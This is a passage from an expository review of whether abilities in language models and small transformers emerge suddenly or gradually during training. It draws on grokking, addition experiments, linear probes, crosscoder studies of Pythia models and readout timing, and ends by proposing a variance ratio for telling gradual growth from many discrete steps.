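This smooth growth differs less from grokking than Fu and colleagues suggest. In Nanda's network, the key frequencies also strengthened smoothly, while test performance changed suddenly. Fu and colleagues tracked the embeddings during pretraining, not performance on a task that depends on them. Their result shows that useful structure can grow steadily in a language model, but an ability built on that structure might still appear suddenly.

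### Addition with and without repeated problems

In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues trained transformers of the same size only on addition, starting from random weights. With numbers of up to nine digits, accuracy on training and test problems rose smoothly to nearly 100%, both with AdamW and with a newer optimiser called Muon.

Three-digit addition went differently, as it has only about 500,000 possible problems with sums up to 999, and training covered them roughly 1,000 times. With AdamW and one random seed, the network fitted its training problems and then grokked, with test accuracy jumping after 1.5 to 2 billion of the 3 billion training tokens. With another seed, test accuracy stayed at chance and the network never fitted all its training problems, so it failed at an earlier stage than a network that memorises but never generalises.

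Fu and colleagues attribute the smooth growth in pretraining to the variety of the data. A language model keeps meeting new text instead of memorising a fixed set of examples, so it has no separate memorising stage. The addition runs fit this explanation but don't test it in isolation, because the two versions also differ in how the tokenizer splits numbers. In the longer sums, each token holds three digits. To add 123,456 and 654,700, the network has to produce 156 as the last token, which is 456 + 700 modulo 1,000. Longer sums therefore contain modular addition as a subproblem, unlike three-digit sums. Fu and colleagues use this difference to explain why only the longer sums reliably produced waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

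Varied training data explains why a model can generalize without a long delay after fitting its training examples better than it explains why an ability grows without a sudden jump. Nanda and Lieberum's transformer still learned five-digit addition through sudden drops in loss when every training example was new.

Smooth growth probably also requires clues that are useful one at a time, and Fu and colleagues found that ordinary text supplies them. They retrained the model with its context cut to short windows and measured κ for the last digit again:

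| Tokens of context | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 0.72 |
| 1,024 (the original) | 0.85 |

The model learned something about last digits even from a single neighbouring token, and it learned more with more context. A model that can learn this way can start reducing its loss from the first training step, much like the full-rank matrix models whose loss fell without a plateau.

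### A lag that remains on varied text

Some delay can persist even when a model rarely sees the same text twice. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models with 35 to 130 million weights for 2,000 steps on web text and tested them on BLiMP's pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For each pair, they identified a critical phrase containing the error and the words needed to judge it. They compared pairs whose phrase appeared word for word in the training text with pairs whose phrase did not.

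In five types of grammar, the models reached 80% accuracy on the exposed pairs before the others. The researchers compared this lag with the lags from 1,000 random divisions of the pairs into groups of the same sizes. For each of the five types, the real lag was significantly longer than the random ones in at least two of three training runs. The researchers required this result for including a type in the main analysis, so they left out a sixth type that met all the earlier criteria but showed no lag.

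The lag need not come from memorising phrases. Muckatira and colleagues counted a phrase as exposed if it occurred anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even if it first occurred after the model had passed 80%. Phrases made of common words are also more likely to occur, and a model early in training may simply handle common words better. Random splits of equal size don't control for this. A fairer comparison would match the two groups on word frequency and count a phrase as exposed only if it had already appeared in training.

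### Features that form before the loss drops

Internal features can also develop during a plateau when training data never repeats. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, such as binary addition and searching a graph, using each training example at most once. The networks had no memorising stage and at first performed poorly on both training and test data. On six of the tasks, the best loss for a given amount of computing barely improved over a wide range and then fell rapidly. Single training runs showed similar drops. When the task was to find the stretch of a number sequence with the largest sum, the plateau was absent with 8 numbers and appeared with longer sequences.

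To study what happens inside the network during the plateau, Naidu and colleagues listed the intermediate results that a standard algorithm would compute. For arithmetic addition, these include the carry. For breadth-first search, which visits the points of a graph in order of distance from a starting point, they include the queue of points still to be visited. The researchers trained linear probes to read these results from the network's internal activity at each position, and compared them with probes on an untrained network.

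Probes could read several of the intermediate results before the loss dropped, and the researchers call these quiet features. They included the carry in addition and multiplication, the queue in breadth-first search, and, in the largest-sum task, whether the previous number was negative. Other results, such as the largest sum ending at the current number, became readable only during or after the drop. Probes could read the carry for the early digits first, so it did not form everywhere at once.

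The researchers then removed the direction that a probe used. If the probe computes w·x + b from the activity x, the smallest change that leaves it with no information is

x* = x − ((w·x + b) / ‖w‖²)·w

The table gives the test loss before and after this change, and after removing a random direction instead.

| Task | Feature removed | Loss before | Loss after | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
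| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | Almost 0 | 0.031 | Almost 0 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of the first number | Almost 0 | 0.789 | 0.00004 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Breadth-first search | Queue | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.005 |
| Largest sum, 64 numbers | Previous number negative | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

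Most of the removals did more harm than removing a random direction, so the networks were using these directions. But after the carry direction was removed, the loss was only 0.031. A network with no information about carries would have to guess most of the output bits, at a loss of nearly 0.7 each, so this network still had most of that information in some other form.

The probes may also overstate what the network has learned. The carry into a column is 1 exactly when the parts of the two numbers to the right of that column add up to at least the column's place value. A linear probe can compute this from the input bits, so it could succeed even if the network has only copied those bits to the correct position. The untrained network only partly controls for this, because it has not learned which bits to copy. Either way, the network was learning something useful while the loss stayed flat,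 but it may have been learning to gather the input bits rather than to compute the carry.

Naidu and colleagues also found that many quiet features, which form before the jump in ability, became harder to read again in the runs that used the most compute. The networks may have replaced these features with other representations, but the study did not investigate this. If they did, the feature that forms before the jump is not always the one that supports the finished ability.

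### Following features with crosscoders

The probes in these studies can find only what a researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds the network's activity at each position from a few of them. Many of these features match something a person can name, such as plural nouns. Autoencoders fitted separately to different stages of training produce different dictionaries, which are hard to match up. A crosscoder avoids this problem by fitting one shared dictionary to copies of the model saved at several stages. Each feature has a separate direction vector for each copy, and the vector's length shows how strong the feature is at that stage.

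*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how features grow. The researchers fitted crosscoders to 32 training snapshots of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Most features that were absent at the start began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. The time each one took to reach its peak varied widely, with some features forming gradually and others appearing abruptly.

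The method is less reliable for judging how abruptly features changed. The last eight copies were saved nearly 14,000 steps apart, so a feature that appears between two of them might have formed in ten steps or over almost a tenth of the run. The crosscoder also treats a feature as inactive when its contribution falls below a threshold. This can hide weak early versions and make growth look steeper. To check the results, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes, including some for the activity of 20 features, and found that probe errors generally fell as vector length rose. The vectors therefore track real changes, but they may miss the weak early stages of some features.

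In the larger model that Ge and colleagues studied, features that help continue repeated text mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, or 7% to 70% of the way through training, whereas Olsson and colleagues had found that induction heads formed in large models within a window of 1% to 2% of training. The basic mechanism may form quickly while the model keeps adding more specialised features that use it. Ge and colleagues studied only a middle layer of the larger model, so features in other layers may have developed at different times.

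A single grammatical ability likewise depended on several features that formed at different times. To continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are", the smaller model used features for plural nouns, which formed first, and features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk", which formed later. The features that contributed most changed during training. Removing a few dozen features was enough to disrupt the ability.

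These results weigh against the claim that discrete learning accounts for a large share of all learning. Loss fell fastest before most of the new features formed, while the models were learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. Features that emerge after step 1,000 can't explain that early fall, even if they form suddenly.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) examines which features matter for grammar at different stages of training. The researchers estimated how much removing a feature would weaken a model's preference for the correct verb, using three models with about a billion weights each. Their measure, RelIE, divides a feature's effect in one copy of the model saved during training by the sum of its effects in all the copies compared. In Pythia, a feature that responds to the word fragment "ans" scored 0.53 after 1 billion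 training tokens, 0.33 after 4 billion and 0.15 after 286 billion. Later copies relied more on broader categories, such as plural nouns for people.

This replacement continued between 4 and 286 billion tokens, although accuracy on the task hardly changed. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features for single languages were replaced by features shared by several, especially languages with Latin script. A model can therefore switch methods, as well as develop a new one, while its accuracy stays flat.

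The study doesn't settle whether features grow suddenly. Bayazit and colleagues compared two or three copies at a time, chosen where accuracy or internal activity had shifted. A feature that is weak in one copy and strong in the next could have grown gradually or suddenly between them. RelIE also measures only relative importance, so a feature whose effect doubled in every copy would keep the same scores.

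### The output layer has its own timing

A jump in a model's answers can also come from its last layer. The unembedding matrix, or readout, holds a row of weights for each token and turns the model's final internal activity into logits. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pythia-1B at step 1,000. After "The keys to the cabinet", the readout from that step gave "is" a higher logit than "are", but the readout from the end of training, applied to the same internal activity, gave "are" the higher logit.

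They tested the gap more systematically in Pythia-6.9B. By step 512, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural, but the model still chose between singular and plural verbs at chance, even with readouts from other intermediate checkpoints. Plotting the model's answers over training would therefore make this knowledge seem to appear later than it did, even if the score were continuous.

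He and colleagues also fitted crosscoders to the readout's weights and found that some features peaked early and decayed, some persisted through training and others emerged late. In the Pythia models, the readout reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. OLMo-2-7B's readout grew more gradually, and most of its features emerged late.

The proportions depend heavily on the analysis. In the main crosscoder for Pythia-1B, 24% of features decayed early, but only 0.02% did when the researchers left out copies of the model saved before step 256. The early reorganisation is better supported, because it appeared in the same window in 20 of the 21 crosscoders fitted to Pythia models and in the next window in the other.

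The task doesn't fix the timing of these changes either. He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. At a quarter of the normal rate, the normal rate, and four times the normal rate, the median peak of the readout's features came at steps 128, 64, and 32, respectively. The gap between what a probe could read and what the model expressed also closed sooner at higher rates, but the final losses differed by no more than 0.06. They ran each setting once, using models with 31 million weights in which the readout was an unusually large part of the network.

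### Telling gradual growth from many small steps

Those who favour discrete learning can reply that the smooth growth of a feature's strength is an average over many small steps. Kangaslahti and colleagues argue that breakthroughs are harder to see in a curve that contains more of them at different times, and that concepts which depend on one another must be learned at different times. In Fu's measurements, probe accuracy is an average over 1,000 numbers, so the model might suddenly learn that 347 is odd and, much later, that 912 is even. The token-level drops in pretraining loss make this plausible, but they don't show that it happens in Fu's model.

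The two views make different predictions about the middle of the rise. Suppose a researcher measures how strongly the embedding of each number encodes whether it is odd or even, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (its final strength). Let m be the average strength and V the variance across numbers, and compute

R = V / (m(1 − m))

R is 1 when every number is either fully learned or not learned at all, whatever the average strength, and close to 0 when all the numbers strengthen together. At an average of 0.5, strengths spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 give an R of about 0.01. The strengths must be continuous, because scoring each number as simply right or wrong always gives an R of 1.

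If the value were near 1, researchers would still need to check timing by saving copies of the model often enough to show that each number rises quickly compared with the average. A value near 0 would rule out separate steps for separate numbers, but not smaller steps shared by all of them. Defenders of discrete learning could keep proposing smaller units, so they need to say in advance what the units are and what the measurement should look like when only some have formed. Minniti and colleagues did this for their two-parity task by calculating the height of the intermediate plateau. For number features in a language model, an equivalent prediction would specify the strengths at which growth should pause, and a curve that passed through them without slowing would be evidence against the prediction.
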